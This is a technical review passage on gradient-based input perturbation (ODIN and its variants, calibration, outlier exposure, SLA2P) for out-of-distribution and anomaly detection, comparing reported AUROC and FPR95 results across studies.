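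These are some of the results, with the plain softmax score first and ODIN second:

| Network and normal data | Anomalies | FPR95 (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 → 4.3 | 0.953 → 0.991 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2 → 44.3 | 0.704 → 0.907 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 45.6 → 25.5 | 0.910 → 0.921 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1 → 47.2 | 0.890 → 0.898 |
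| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8 → 81.4 | 0.761 → 0.767 |

In the Wide ResNet example, FPR95 fell by 20 percentage points, but AUROC rose by only 0.011 and AUPR-In fell from 0.897 to 0.890. AUPR-In is the area under a curve of precision (the share of accepted images that are normal) against the share of normal images accepted. It depends heavily on the images with the lowest anomaly scores, because a few anomalies reduce precision sharply when the detector has accepted few images. ODIN therefore accepted fewer anomalies at the 95% threshold but probably placed more of them among the lowest-scoring images, which tuning for FPR95 alone does not prevent.

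The gains were also small when the anomalies resembled the normal data, as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 resemble each other.

### How much of the gain came from the perturbation

Liang and colleagues varied temperature and step size separately and found that each could improve detection. Another of their experiments allows a rough division of the gain. They tuned ODIN on one anomaly set and tested it on the others. When they tuned on cropped LSUN scenes, the best settings for the CIFAR-10 networks were T = 1,000 and ε = 0, so the resulting detector used temperature alone. Tuning on cropped TinyImageNet photographs gave the same temperature with a perturbation. For the DenseNet, the FPR95 values (in %) were:

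| Anomalies | Plain softmax | Temperature only | Temperature and perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| iSUN | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |

In ODIN's best-known result, the fall from 34.7% to 4.3%, temperature scaling accounts for 28.1 of the 30.4 percentage points and the perturbation for 2.3. On the next three sets, the perturbation accounts for about a fifth of the reduction. These shares depend on the order in which the two are applied, since a perturbation applied first would have had more errors to remove. The perturbation removed about a third of the errors left after temperature scaling on cropped TinyImageNet and about half on the next three sets. It made detection worse on cropped LSUN.

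The perturbation contributed more on the larger Wide ResNet. For shrunken TinyImageNet photographs, temperature scaling lowered FPR95 from 45.6% to 32.9%, and the perturbation lowered it further to 25.5%. Cropped LSUN was again the exception, with FPR95 rising from 21.8% to 28.1%.

In a few of Liang and colleagues' experiments, the tuned temperature was T = 1, the same as in the plain softmax score, so any difference between ODIN and that score came from the perturbation. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the perturbation reduced FPR95 on uniform noise from 88.3% to 0.5% and raised AUROC from 0.832 to 0.995. The effect on Gaussian noise was just as large. But when they trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as anomalies, the perturbation reduced FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1% and raised AUROC from 0.766 to 0.778. Perturbation alone can therefore separate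 photographs from noise almost perfectly but do little to detect unfamiliar objects in familiar-looking photographs. For a classifier of handwritten digits, they set ε to zero, so ODIN's gains came entirely from temperature.

### Moving an image towards the nearest class mean

In 2018 Lee and colleagues applied input perturbation to a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from a class mean, relative to how much those features normally vary. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, give its formula. Converted to an anomaly score, for the features φ(x) of one layer, it is

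s(x) = minᵢ (φ(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the mean feature vector of class i, and Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 1. An input that differs from the nearest class mean by 2 in only the first feature scores 4/4 = 1. One that differs by 2 in only the second scores 4/1 = 4, because a deviation of that size is rarer in that feature. The full detector computes a weighted sum of the scores from several layers, using weights that Lee and colleagues fitted on a small set of normal and anomalous images.

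For a single layer, the perturbation moves the image's features closer to the nearest class mean. With one class and Σ equal to the identity matrix, the score would be Deep SVDD's squared distance from a centre, so the condition for a gain is similar. Unlike Deep SVDD, the Mahalanobis detector uses class labels to learn its features and compute its means.

Hsu and colleagues compared several scores, including this one, with and without perturbation on a ResNet-34 classifier trained on CIFAR-100. They report that perturbation improved performance or left it unchanged for every score. They averaged the results over eight anomaly sets, which can hide drops in performance on individual sets.

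They also compared their version of the Mahalanobis detector, which weights all layers equally and uses no anomalies for tuning, with Lee and colleagues' original results. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and street-view house numbers (SVHN) as anomalies, AUROC was 0.899 for their version and 0.972 for the original. Both versions perturb the image, and they differ in their layer weights as well as in how they choose ε, so this difference does not measure the effect of the perturbation.

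### Choosing the step size from normal data alone

Tuning on examples of the anomalies is often impossible, because nobody knows in advance what they will look like. Hsu and colleagues choose ε using normal validation images only. They perturb these images with six step sizes (0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08) and keep the one that gives the lowest total anomaly score:

ε* = argmin_ε Σₓ s(x′), summed over normal images x

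A larger ε lowers the scores only up to a point, because the slopes change along the way and still larger steps raise the scores again. If the first-order formula held at every step size, the search would always end at 0.08. Instead, it finds the best value on the grid before the scores of normal images start to rise. Because the grid is coarse and may overshoot, Hsu and colleagues suggest halving the result.

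The search does not measure how anomalies respond, so Hsu and colleagues rely on Liang and colleagues' finding that normal images respond more strongly. Where this is false, the rule can select a harmful step. In the factory example where faulty parts have the larger gradients, larger steps further lower the sound parts' scores, so the rule favours them even though AUROC falls. The rule also cannot leave the images unchanged, because the grid does not include a step of zero.

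*Generalized ODIN* also changes the classifier. An ordinary softmax classifier treats every image as belonging to one of its classes. Suppose an unfamiliar image has a 0.1 probability of being normal and a 0.09 probability of being both normal and a dog. The classifier outputs the probability that the image is a dog given that it is normal, which is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. To separate the joint probability from the probability of being normal, Hsu and colleagues compute each logit as a ratio, fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x)/g(x). The denominator g lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for all classes, so it works like a temperature that the network computes for each image. Training uses the ratio, but the anomaly score uses only the numerator, −maxᵢ hᵢ(x). Training does not force h and g to match the two probabilities, so they tested three forms of h: an inner product, a negative squared distance from a learned class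 centre, and a cosine similarity.

They report AUROC for ResNet-34 classifiers with and without perturbation on eight anomaly sets, which are Liang and colleagues' seven and SVHN. The averages across the eight sets are:

| Form of h | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-10, with | CIFAR-100, without | CIFAR-100, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 0.970 | 0.986 | 0.723 | 0.833 |
| Squared distance | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.951 | 0.965 |
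| Cosine similarity | 0.979 | 0.978 | 0.942 | 0.962 |

The three scores, two training sets and eight anomaly sets make 48 comparisons. Perturbation raised AUROC in 38 of them, lowered it in nine and left it unchanged in one. Five of the nine decreases were on SVHN and three were on cropped LSUN scenes. For the LSUN scenes, AUROC fell with all three scores when the training set was CIFAR-10 but rose with all three when it was CIFAR-100. The step sizes that Liang and colleagues' tuning selected for these scenes show the same contrast between the two training sets. In both studies, the effect of perturbation on these anomalies therefore depends on the normal data, even though the studies use different networks and scores.

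The inner-product score's large gain on CIFAR-100 comes partly from noise images. Without the two noise sets, perturbation raises its average from 0.826 to 0.877. For the other two scores, the new classifier helps far more than the perturbation. The plain softmax score of an ordinary ResNet-34 averages 0.725 on CIFAR-100, while the squared-distance version reaches 0.951 before perturbation, which adds 0.014.

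Hsu and colleagues also ran ODIN itself, with T fixed at 1,000 and ε chosen using normal images. On CIFAR-100 it beat the plain softmax score on all eight anomaly sets. On CIFAR-10 it scored lower than softmax on all six sets of photographs, most clearly on SVHN, where ODIN's AUROC was 0.639 and softmax's was 0.877. Temperature and perturbation both changed, so either could have caused the lower scores.

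### A one-class detector that borrows a classifier's gradient

Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, combined a one-class detector with a supervised gradient. They fitted a one-class support vector machine (SVM) to the features that an early layer of a CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 classifier produces for normal images. The SVM draws a boundary around normal data without using labels. They chose early layers because later ones specialise in telling the normal classes apart. To find the best layer, they compared detection errors on a set of anomalies, which was TinyImageNet for the CIFAR networks.

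The perturbation follows the gradient of the classifier's top log-probability, not that of the SVM's score. Abdelzad and colleagues then pass the altered image through the early layers and let the SVM score the result. The first-order formula changes accordingly. If s is the SVM's anomaly score and c is the classifier's, then

s(x′) ≈ s(x) − ε · Σᵢ sign(∂c/∂xᵢ) · ∂s/∂xᵢ

A perturbation along the SVM's own gradient would always lower the SVM's score s to first order, but this one follows the classifier's gradient and can raise s. Suppose brightening either of two pixels lowers the classifier's score, while s has a slope of 3 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. The perturbation brightens both pixels by ε, which raises s by 2ε, whereas following the SVM's gradient would lower s by 4ε. The effect on s can therefore depend as much on how well the two gradients agree as on their size.

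Even so, perturbing inputs with the borrowed gradient often helped. For a VGG-16 convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet images as anomalies, FPR95 fell from 51.9% to 21.9% and AUROC rose from 0.911 to 0.954. FPR95 on TinyImageNet also fell for the other three networks, for example from 7.9% to 5.5% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, perturbation did not change the results for three of the four networks, as would happen if tuning had set ε to zero. Abdelzad and colleagues tuned ε on a random fifth of the out-of-distribution images, so these gains required examples of anomalies, although fitting the SVM did not.

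Abdelzad and colleagues did not test whether one-class detectors benefit from input perturbations based on their own gradients. They took both the features and the perturbation from a network trained with class labels, and did not try the SVM's gradient.

### i-ODIN and ODIN's current standing

The results so far date from 2017 to 2020. A 2026 variant called i-ODIN, from *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, perturbs only the pixel values where the gradient is largest. It computes the same gradient as ODIN, selects a chosen percentage of entries by absolute size, and leaves all other values unchanged. The best results came from changing a single colour value in the whole image. To first order, the anomaly score then falls by ε times the largest absolute gradient entry, instead of ε times the sum of all of them:

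s(x′) ≈ s(x) − ε · maxᵢ |∂s/∂xᵢ|

The paper compares the two methods on OpenOOD, a standard suite of out-of-distribution tests that separates "near" anomalies, which resemble the normal data, from "far" ones, such as digits and textures. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, i-ODIN raised the average AUROC for near anomalies from 0.829 to 0.879 and reduced FPR95 from 76.2% to 55.8%. AUROC rose less on CIFAR-100, from 0.799 to 0.811, and on ImageNet with 1,000 classes, from 0.748 to 0.769. For far anomalies on a 200-class version of ImageNet, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.917 to 0.912.

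These gains may come from perturbing less rather than from choosing the right pixel. If the gradient is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, changing one of them has 1/3,072 of the effect of changing them all at the same ε. i-ODIN should then behave almost like ODIN with no perturbation. At a high temperature, unperturbed ODIN ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the average of the others, which should be close to ranking them by the top logit itself. The paper includes this simpler score, which involves no perturbation, among its baselines. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, the AUROC values are:

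| Anomalies | ODIN | i-ODIN | Top logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.838 | 0.789 | 0.789 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.745 | 0.816 | 0.817 |
| Textures | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.798 |

i-ODIN matches the top logit to within 0.001 on every set. It gives up ODIN's gain on handwritten digits and avoids ODIN's loss on house numbers. A run of i-ODIN with ε = 0 would settle the matter, but the paper does not include one.

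ODIN is no longer among the strongest methods on these tests. For near anomalies on CIFAR-10, it has an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.880 for the plain softmax score, and ranks thirteenth among 22 methods that leave the trained classifier unchanged. The best method, FDBD, reaches 0.904. ODIN does better for far anomalies on CIFAR-100, averaging 0.814 against 0.785 for plain softmax and ranking eighth. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it scores 0.873 against 0.888 for plain softmax. OpenOOD's standard search tries only two step sizes, 0.0014 and 0.0028, so ODIN must perturb every image even where no perturbation would be best.

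*Generalized ODIN* performs better in the same comparison. For far anomalies on CIFAR-100, it reaches an AUROC of 0.885, higher than any other method except the paper's own method. But on the 100-class ImageNet, its AUROC of 0.858 is below that of plain softmax.

The same paper reports a test that better isolates the effect of the perturbation, using two supervised classifiers with only two classes each. In such a classifier, the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, and a larger gap gives a higher probability at any temperature. Temperature therefore cannot change how inputs are ranked, except through ties that rounding creates or removes, so any other difference in ranking between ODIN and plain softmax comes from the perturbation. One classifier separates land birds from water birds, and the other separates faces with grey hair from faces without it. Averaged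 over five sets of unrelated photographs, ODIN raised AUROC from 0.798 to 0.852 for the birds and from 0.967 to 0.997 for the faces. The search for the perturbation's step size allowed larger steps than OpenOOD's standard search.

For the faces, FPR95 also fell, from 9.4% to 0.9%. For the birds, it rose from 50.9% to 69.0%, even though AUROC improved. FPR95 reached 100% on two of the five sets, so a threshold that accepts 95% of bird photographs would also accept every anomaly in those two sets.

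## Experiments comparing supervised, calibrated and one-class training

One could test whether training affects the gain from input perturbation by training several detectors on the same normal data with different losses, calibrating some of them, and scoring each with and without the gradient step. *Post-Hoc Calibrated Anomaly Detection* (Gloumeau, 2025), a preprint, comes closest to this. Its abstract reports that Platt scaling and Beta calibration improved results with gradient-based input perturbation. It also reports that results improved when a model trained with an unsupervised loss was trained further with a "strictly proper" loss.

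The abstract contains no AUROC values and names no datasets, step sizes or baselines. It is evidence that one author saw improvements, but readers can't tell from it how large they were, how many training runs they were based on, or whether the step ever lowered performance.

### Further training with labelled anomalies

A loss is strictly proper if its average is lowest only when the model outputs the true probability. Suppose 80% of the inputs in a group are anomalous and the model gives every input in the group a probability q of being anomalous. The average cross-entropy is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.8. The average absolute error is 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q, which is lowest at q = 1, so absolute error is not proper.

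Deep SVDD's loss is an average squared distance and involves no probability. To continue its training with cross-entropy, one needs labelled anomalies and a formula that turns distance into probability. The hypersphere classifier has such a formula. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, put the centre at the origin and set the probability that x is normal to exp(−‖φ(x)‖²). The cross-entropy losses are then

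normal input: ‖φ(x)‖²

outlier: −ln(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²))

Without outliers, this loss is the same as Deep SVDD's with c = 0. The outlier term pushes outliers away from the centre, much more strongly when they are close. Its slope is −9.5 at a squared distance of 0.1 and −0.05 at 3. Deep SAD, an earlier extension of Deep SVDD, also draws normal inputs towards the centre and pushes known anomalies away, but its loss does not come from a probability. The plain binary classifier uses cross-entropy too.

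Liznerski and colleagues compared all four losses without any input perturbation. In most of their tests, one class of a dataset is normal and the others are anomalies. The outliers are web images for CIFAR-10 and pictures from the large ImageNet-22K collection for the other sets in this table of average AUROCs:

| Normal data | Deep SVDD | Deep SAD | Hypersphere classifier | Binary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
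| CIFAR-10 | 0.648 | 0.945 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 0.611 | 0.967 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 0.590 | 0.811 | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| Textures (DTD) | 0.568 | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.733 |
| Factory products (MVTec-AD) | 0.640 | 0.661 | 0.701 | 0.661 |

Of the four methods, only Deep SVDD is trained without outliers. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC is 0.311 lower than the hypersphere classifier's, although both score an input by its distance from a centre. Perturbation added far less to the AUROC of Hsu and colleagues' squared-distance score, 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and 0.014 on CIFAR-100. Their classifiers had several normal classes, so the tasks differ, but the contrast shows how easily the effect of outlier labels could obscure that of perturbation. If an experiment compares unperturbed Deep SVDD with a version that has been trained further on outliers and is tested on perturbed inputs,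 nearly all of the gain may come from the outliers.

The outliers help much less with factory products, because random web photographs don't look like scratched screws or torn carpet. The results also vary a lot between training runs. Liznerski and colleagues used ten random seeds for most of their experiments but only two for MVTec-AD. On wood, the binary classifier's AUROC was 0.757 with a standard deviation of 0.206. A gain of 0.01 or 0.02 from perturbation in a single run on this dataset would be indistinguishable from chance, unless scores from the same trained network are compared with and without perturbation.

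The choice of outliers matters most when there are few of them. Liznerski and colleagues searched for the single training outliers that gave the best and worst AUROC on CIFAR-10's test images. The binary classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.316 to 0.699 and the hypersphere classifier's from 0.433 to 0.777. With random outliers, the hypersphere classifier performed better until the binary classifier had about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet. Whether further training on a small labelled set succeeds could therefore depend on which anomalies the set contains and on the form of the score, with or without a gradient step.

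Proper losses can be used without labelled anomalies. *A loss framework for calibrated anomaly detection* (2018) defines an anomaly as a point where the data density is low, and derives a modified proper loss for estimating the density only at such points. A detector calibrated in this sense gives a confidence based on how rare an input is. By contrast, Gloumeau's calibration sets contain labelled anomalies, so the probabilities depend on which anomalies are included and how many.

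### Can Platt scaling make the step more useful?

With a positive slope, calibration changes neither the image that a sign step produces nor the ranking. Given this invariance, Platt scaling and Beta calibration should add nothing to the AUROC of a perturbed detector. In the favourable case of the factory example, the step raises AUROC from 0.75 to 1.0 with or without calibration. Comparing the original detector with one that is both calibrated and perturbed would therefore show a gain of 0.25, all of it due to the step. Gloumeau's wording fits this comparison, but it also fits a comparison of two perturbed detectors, one calibrated and one not. Only the second comparison would conflict with the invariance result.

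The improvement may also concern something other than ranking. Hendrycks and colleagues, in their outlier exposure paper, rescaled a classifier's top probability p from the range between 1/k and 1, where k is the number of classes, to the range between 0 and 1:

(p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With ten classes, a confidence of 0.1 becomes 0 and 0.55 becomes 0.5. The classifier's confidence in an image of noise can therefore be 0, and the rescaling improved the calibration measures. It cannot change AUROC or the signs of the gradient, because it only subtracts a constant and divides by a positive constant.

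One finding in Gloumeau's abstract suggests that the simplest explanation may be wrong. Calibration was sometimes more effective when the labelled anomalies in the calibration set were random synthetic "spectral" data, and Gloumeau concludes that outlier exposure is superior only for the initial training. The invariance result implies that AUROC is the same for every calibration set. If the finding concerns Platt or Beta calibration, either the measure of effectiveness depends on the probabilities themselves or the procedure breaks one of the conditions of the invariance result. If it concerns further training, it doesn't conflict with the invariance result, because further training changes the detector.

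A binary detector could easily break the condition that the direction of the step must not depend on the predicted label. Calibration moves the point at which the predicted label changes, and the calibration set determines how far. In the example of the four factory parts, the sound parts have scores of 1.0 and 2.0 and gradient norms of 30, while the faulty ones have scores of 1.8 and 2.9 and gradient norms of 5. If the scores are logits and the detector moves each photograph towards its predicted label, as unmodified ODIN would, then a step of 0.04 raises every score, because all four logits are positive and the detector predicts "faulty" for each part. The sound parts end up at 2.2 and 3.2 and the faulty ones at 2.0 and 3.1, for an AUROC of 0.25. Platt scaling with α = 1 and β = −3 makes all four predictions "sound", so the same step lowers every score and AUROC is 1.0. Calibration without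 the step leaves AUROC at 0.75. With this procedure, calibration would make perturbation more useful because it corrects the direction of the step.

The calibrator's slope could also be negative. *CDGP* (2026), which describes a method for finding defects with only image-level labels, fits a logistic calibrator on a held-out fifth of the training images and forces its slope to be non-negative so that it cannot reverse the ranking. Without that constraint, calibration on real defects could correct a detector that performs worse than chance. In Liznerski and colleagues' tests, Deep SAD's AUROC for screws was 0.390. A negative slope would raise this to 0.610 without any perturbation, and would also reverse the direction of a later perturbation step.

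Gloumeau's abstract also covers localisation, which means marking the faulty region of an image. A localisation model produces a map of scores, but a gradient step differentiates a single number. If that number is the sum of the calibrated scores in the map, calibration can change the direction of the step, as it can when a detector sums calibrated patch scores.

Some methods called calibration add new information to a score instead of only transforming it. *Reliability-Aware Prototype Calibration for Frozen Pose-Flow Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) keeps a detector of unusual human movement fixed and corrects its likelihood score with a second measure, how far the movement deviates from typical examples. This raised performance by an average of 2.03 points across two detectors and four datasets, with no gradient step. Platt scaling and Beta calibration take only one score as input, so this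 kind of correction cannot explain Gloumeau's result unless the procedure included another signal.

The abstract does not describe the procedure in enough detail to choose between these explanations. A simple check would be to compare the perturbed images pixel by pixel before and after calibration. If they are identical and the slope is positive, calibration cannot have contributed to AUROC. If they differ, using the gradient of the uncalibrated score for both detectors would show how much of the gain depends on the changed step. The study is a single-author preprint and would also need independent repetition. Neither Liznerski and colleagues nor the other calibration studies described here combine Platt scaling with a gradient step.

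### Calibration during training

A loss that discourages overconfidence changes the network itself, so it can change the gradients around normal and anomalous inputs by different amounts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested such a loss with ODIN. They added a term for outliers to a classifier's usual cross-entropy:

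loss = −ln p_y(x) on normal images + β · KL(U ‖ p(x)) on outliers

Here y is the correct class, and β sets the weight of the outlier term. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the class probabilities are from the uniform distribution U. With N classes, it is

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ − ln N

For ten classes, the KL divergence KL(U‖P) between the uniform distribution U and the classifier's predicted distribution P is 0 if all predicted probabilities are equal and 1.85 if one is 0.91 and the others are 0.01. Training minimizes this divergence on outliers, which makes the classifier less confident on them, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' later work.

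The invariance result covers only calibration applied after training, such as Platt scaling. It does not apply to calibration through the confidence loss, so findings about one kind cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

The confidence loss did improve calibration in the ordinary sense. Lee and colleagues sorted predictions into 20 groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the average gap was 18.5% with ordinary training. It was 14.6% with a version of the confidence loss that takes its outliers from a second network, trained to generate images near the edge of the normal data. Fitting a temperature after ordinary training reduced the gap more, to 7.1%, and combining the temperature with the confidence loss gave 6.2%.

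For the ODIN test, they trained AlexNet classifiers on SVHN house numbers or on CIFAR-10, each time using the other dataset as outliers for the confidence loss. These are the AUROC values for the plain softmax score and for ODIN:

| Normal data | Anomalies | Ordinary loss, softmax → ODIN | Confidence loss, softmax → ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 (outliers in training) | 0.880 → 0.891 | 1.000 → 0.992 |
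| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 0.894 → 0.905 | 1.000 → 0.993 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 0.898 → 0.918 | 1.000 → 0.993 |
| SVHN | Gaussian noise | 0.942 → 0.970 | 1.000 → 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (outliers in training) | 0.710 → 0.867 | 0.999 → 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.592 → 0.691 | 0.521 → 0.656 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.563 → 0.719 | 0.515 → 0.671 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.496 → 0.709 | 0.135 → 0.572 |

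With ordinary training, ODIN raised AUROC in all eight cases. With the confidence loss, it raised AUROC in three cases and lowered it in five, and in all five the plain score was already almost perfect. In the three cases where AUROC rose, it rose at least as much as with ordinary training, but it started and finished lower. Training CIFAR-10 classifiers to give low-confidence predictions on house numbers had made them worse at detecting other anomalies, and ODIN only partly made up for this.

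In the same three cases that showed gains, ODIN slightly worsened FPR95, the share of anomalies a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal images. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with the confidence loss, FPR95 rose from 89.9% to 91.6% on TinyImageNet, from 91.9% to 92.9% on LSUN and from 99.0% to 100% on noise.

Some of the reported values must be wrong. For the SVHN classifier with the confidence loss, the best threshold after ODIN classifies at least 99.8% of images correctly, counting both groups equally. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.995, but the table lists 0.992 and 0.993. The four decreases in AUROC on SVHN may therefore come from how the software computed the area under the curve. For the CIFAR-10 classifier and Gaussian noise, the best accuracy after ODIN is listed as 40.4%, although accepting every image would give 50%.

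Tied scores may explain even larger discrepancies. Lee and colleagues also trained a VGG classifier on CIFAR-10 with an extra class for outliers and used the probability of that class as the anomaly score. On TinyImageNet, its AUROC rose from 0.052 to 0.473 with ODIN. An AUROC of 0.052 would mean that nearly every anomaly scored as more normal than the normal images, and with equal numbers of both, AUPR-In could then be at most about 0.36. But the reported AUPR-In is 0.507, about what would result if most images had the same score. The probability of the extra class may have rounded to zero in both groups. In that case, counting ties as half would have given an AUROC near 0.5 without ODIN, and ODIN would not have improved it.

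The experiment also cannot separate the effects of perturbation and temperature, because Lee and colleagues chose the two together. They tried five temperatures and three step sizes (0, 0.0001 and 0.001) and selected the settings using detection error on validation images. They used 1,000 images from each anomaly set to tune the training, so the settings depended on examples of the anomalies used in the test. They also report the best test result for each method, which tends to favour ODIN because it has more settings to try, and they do not report variation between training runs.

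Their gradient maps are more direct evidence on whether labels shape the gradients. The maps show how strongly each pixel influences the top class. After ordinary training, they were sharp for both normal images and anomalies. After training with the confidence loss, they were sharp only for normal images, and with SVHN as normal data the gradients on anomalies almost vanished. ODIN's step relies on this difference. However, the maps cover only a few example images and were made with guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network, so they do not give the gradient norms of images with equal scores. With SVHN as normal data, training with the confidence loss also separated normal images from anomalies almost completely, leaving very few wrongly ordered pairs for the step to correct.

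*PCU* (perturbation-calibrated uncertainty) trains an encoder without anomaly labels on images with known levels of corruption, so that the features move further as the corruption grows. Its anomaly score includes how sensitive the features are to such changes. The method trains the network's sensitivity directly instead of relying on class boundaries or outliers to produce it. It does not test ODIN's step, because its corruptions do not follow the gradient of the anomaly score.

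## Experiments on detectors trained without anomalies

ODIN usually scores an input by the top softmax probability of a classifier with labelled classes. In *SLA2P*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021) obtained such a score without labels by making up the classes. With an autoencoder, gradient descent can instead move an input towards normal data, or adjust the compressed code from which the network rebuilds the input.

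### How SLA2P works

SLA2P starts from an unlabelled collection that mixes normal items with a smaller number of anomalies. It trains on this collection and then ranks the same items. The training data of a one-class detector would contain no anomalies at all. Here they are present, but nobody has marked them. The steps are as follows:

1. A fixed procedure turns each item into a list of features, which SLA2P scales to a vector v of length 1. For images, the features come from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For text, they come from word frequencies, and for tables they are the raw values.
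2. SLA2P multiplies v by M random matrices Aₘ, whose entries come from a standard normal distribution. Each product vₘ = Aₘv is a random projection of the item. In most experiments, M is 256 and each projection has 256 entries.
3. The number of the matrix, m, serves as a class label. A small network learns to tell which matrix produced a given projection.
4. Each projection moves in the direction that lowers the network's confidence in the class it predicts:

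   v′ₘ = vₘ − η · ∇ log p_ŷ(vₘ)

5. The network classifies the altered projections. The anomaly score is the average squared distance between its probabilities and the correct answer eₘ, which is 1 for class m and 0 for the others:

   s = (1/M) Σₘ ‖p(v′ₘ) − eₘ‖²

Suppose there are only four matrices and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The squared distance is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. If the step lowers the 0.7 to 0.4 and raises the others to 0.2, the distance rises to 0.48.

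The made-up task is useful because normal items outnumber the anomalies and resemble one another, so the network learns to recognise their projections sooner. Wang and colleagues stop training early, usually at 60% accuracy, because a network that recognised every projection could no longer separate normal items from anomalies. They also prove that random projections roughly preserve distances. Their bound implies that, for projections with 256 entries, the squared distance between two items changes by at most 50% after rescaling, with a probability above 99.9%.

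### A step against the classifier's confidence

SLA2P's step changes features instead of pixels. It lowers the classifier's confidence, as the step in Chen and colleagues' PRO does, whereas ODIN's step raises it. Unlike both, SLA2P uses the gradient itself and not only the signs of its entries. To first order, the log-probability of the predicted class therefore falls by η‖∇ log p_ŷ‖₂², where ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean length. For a projection whose gradient is three times as long, the decrease is nine times as large, because both the step length and the slope triple.

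Confident predictions produce small gradients. The gradient of the log-probability is a weighted sum over the classes that were not predicted, with weights that add up to 1 − p_ŷ at T = 1. They total 0.01 for a projection classified with 99% confidence and 0.40 for one classified with 60%, so the step will usually move the first much less. This may explain why Wang and colleagues found that the step raised the anomaly scores of both normal and anomalous items, but raised those of normal items less. Even if the effect on each projection depended only on its confidence, the step could reorder items, because the final score averages over all 256 projections.

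The step can also work against detection, because it lowers the probability of the predicted class even when that class is wrong. Suppose the network gives the correct matrix a probability of 0.2, a wrong one 0.6 and the other two 0.1 each. The squared distance is 1.02. If the step lowers the 0.6 to 0.3 and the other three rise in proportion, the distance falls to 0.57. A network whose training stops at 60% accuracy makes many such errors, presumably more often on anomalies.

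### SLA2P with and without the perturbation

Wang and colleagues tested SLA2P on three image collections, two text collections and two tables. For images and text, each class in turn was normal, and random items from the other classes were the anomalies. They varied the number of anomalies per normal item from 0.1 to 0.5 and averaged five runs. These are the AUROC values without and with the perturbation:

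| Data | 0.1 anomalies per normal item | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.908 → 0.916 | 0.877 → 0.877 | 0.846 → 0.847 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.875 → 0.915 | 0.850 → 0.855 | 0.825 → 0.820 |
| Caltech 101 (photographs) | 0.964 → 0.964 | 0.951 → 0.954 | 0.936 → 0.963 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 0.908 → 0.932 | 0.863 → 0.902 | 0.845 → 0.866 |
| Reuters-21578 (text) | 0.935 → 0.958 | 0.881 → 0.955 | 0.829 → 0.861 |

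On KDDCUP99, a table of about 494,000 network connections, AUROC rose from 0.970 to 0.976. On Arrhythmia, a table of 452 heart patients, it rose from 0.799 to 0.989. Before rounding, the perturbation raised AUROC in 16 of the 17 comparisons and lowered it in one, on CIFAR-100 with the most anomalies. (The paper's text credits the perturbed version with 0.825 in that case, but its table lists this value for the unperturbed one.)

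Arrhythmia showed by far the largest gain, but it may depend on the choice of η. The area under the precision-recall curve, with anomalies as the positive class, rose from 0.468 to 0.906. When Wang and colleagues varied η and the accuracy at which training stops, they reported values above 0.50 for a wide range of settings, but that threshold is only slightly above the result without perturbation. They used an η of 10 for 20 Newsgroups, 100 for Reuters, 10,000 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 elsewhere. Without labels, a user can't calculate AUROC to compare settings. Wang and colleagues recommend an η of 1,000 with training stopped at 60% accuracy as adequate for most tasks.

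### Whether the labels have to be real

The image features came from a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labelled classes, so the image results do not show that the perturbation works without labels. The text and table results are better evidence because their features involved no trained network. The gains were also larger there, with AUROC rising by an average of 0.036 for text, compared with 0.009 for images. A detector can therefore gain from perturbation when its training used neither real classes nor labelled anomalies.

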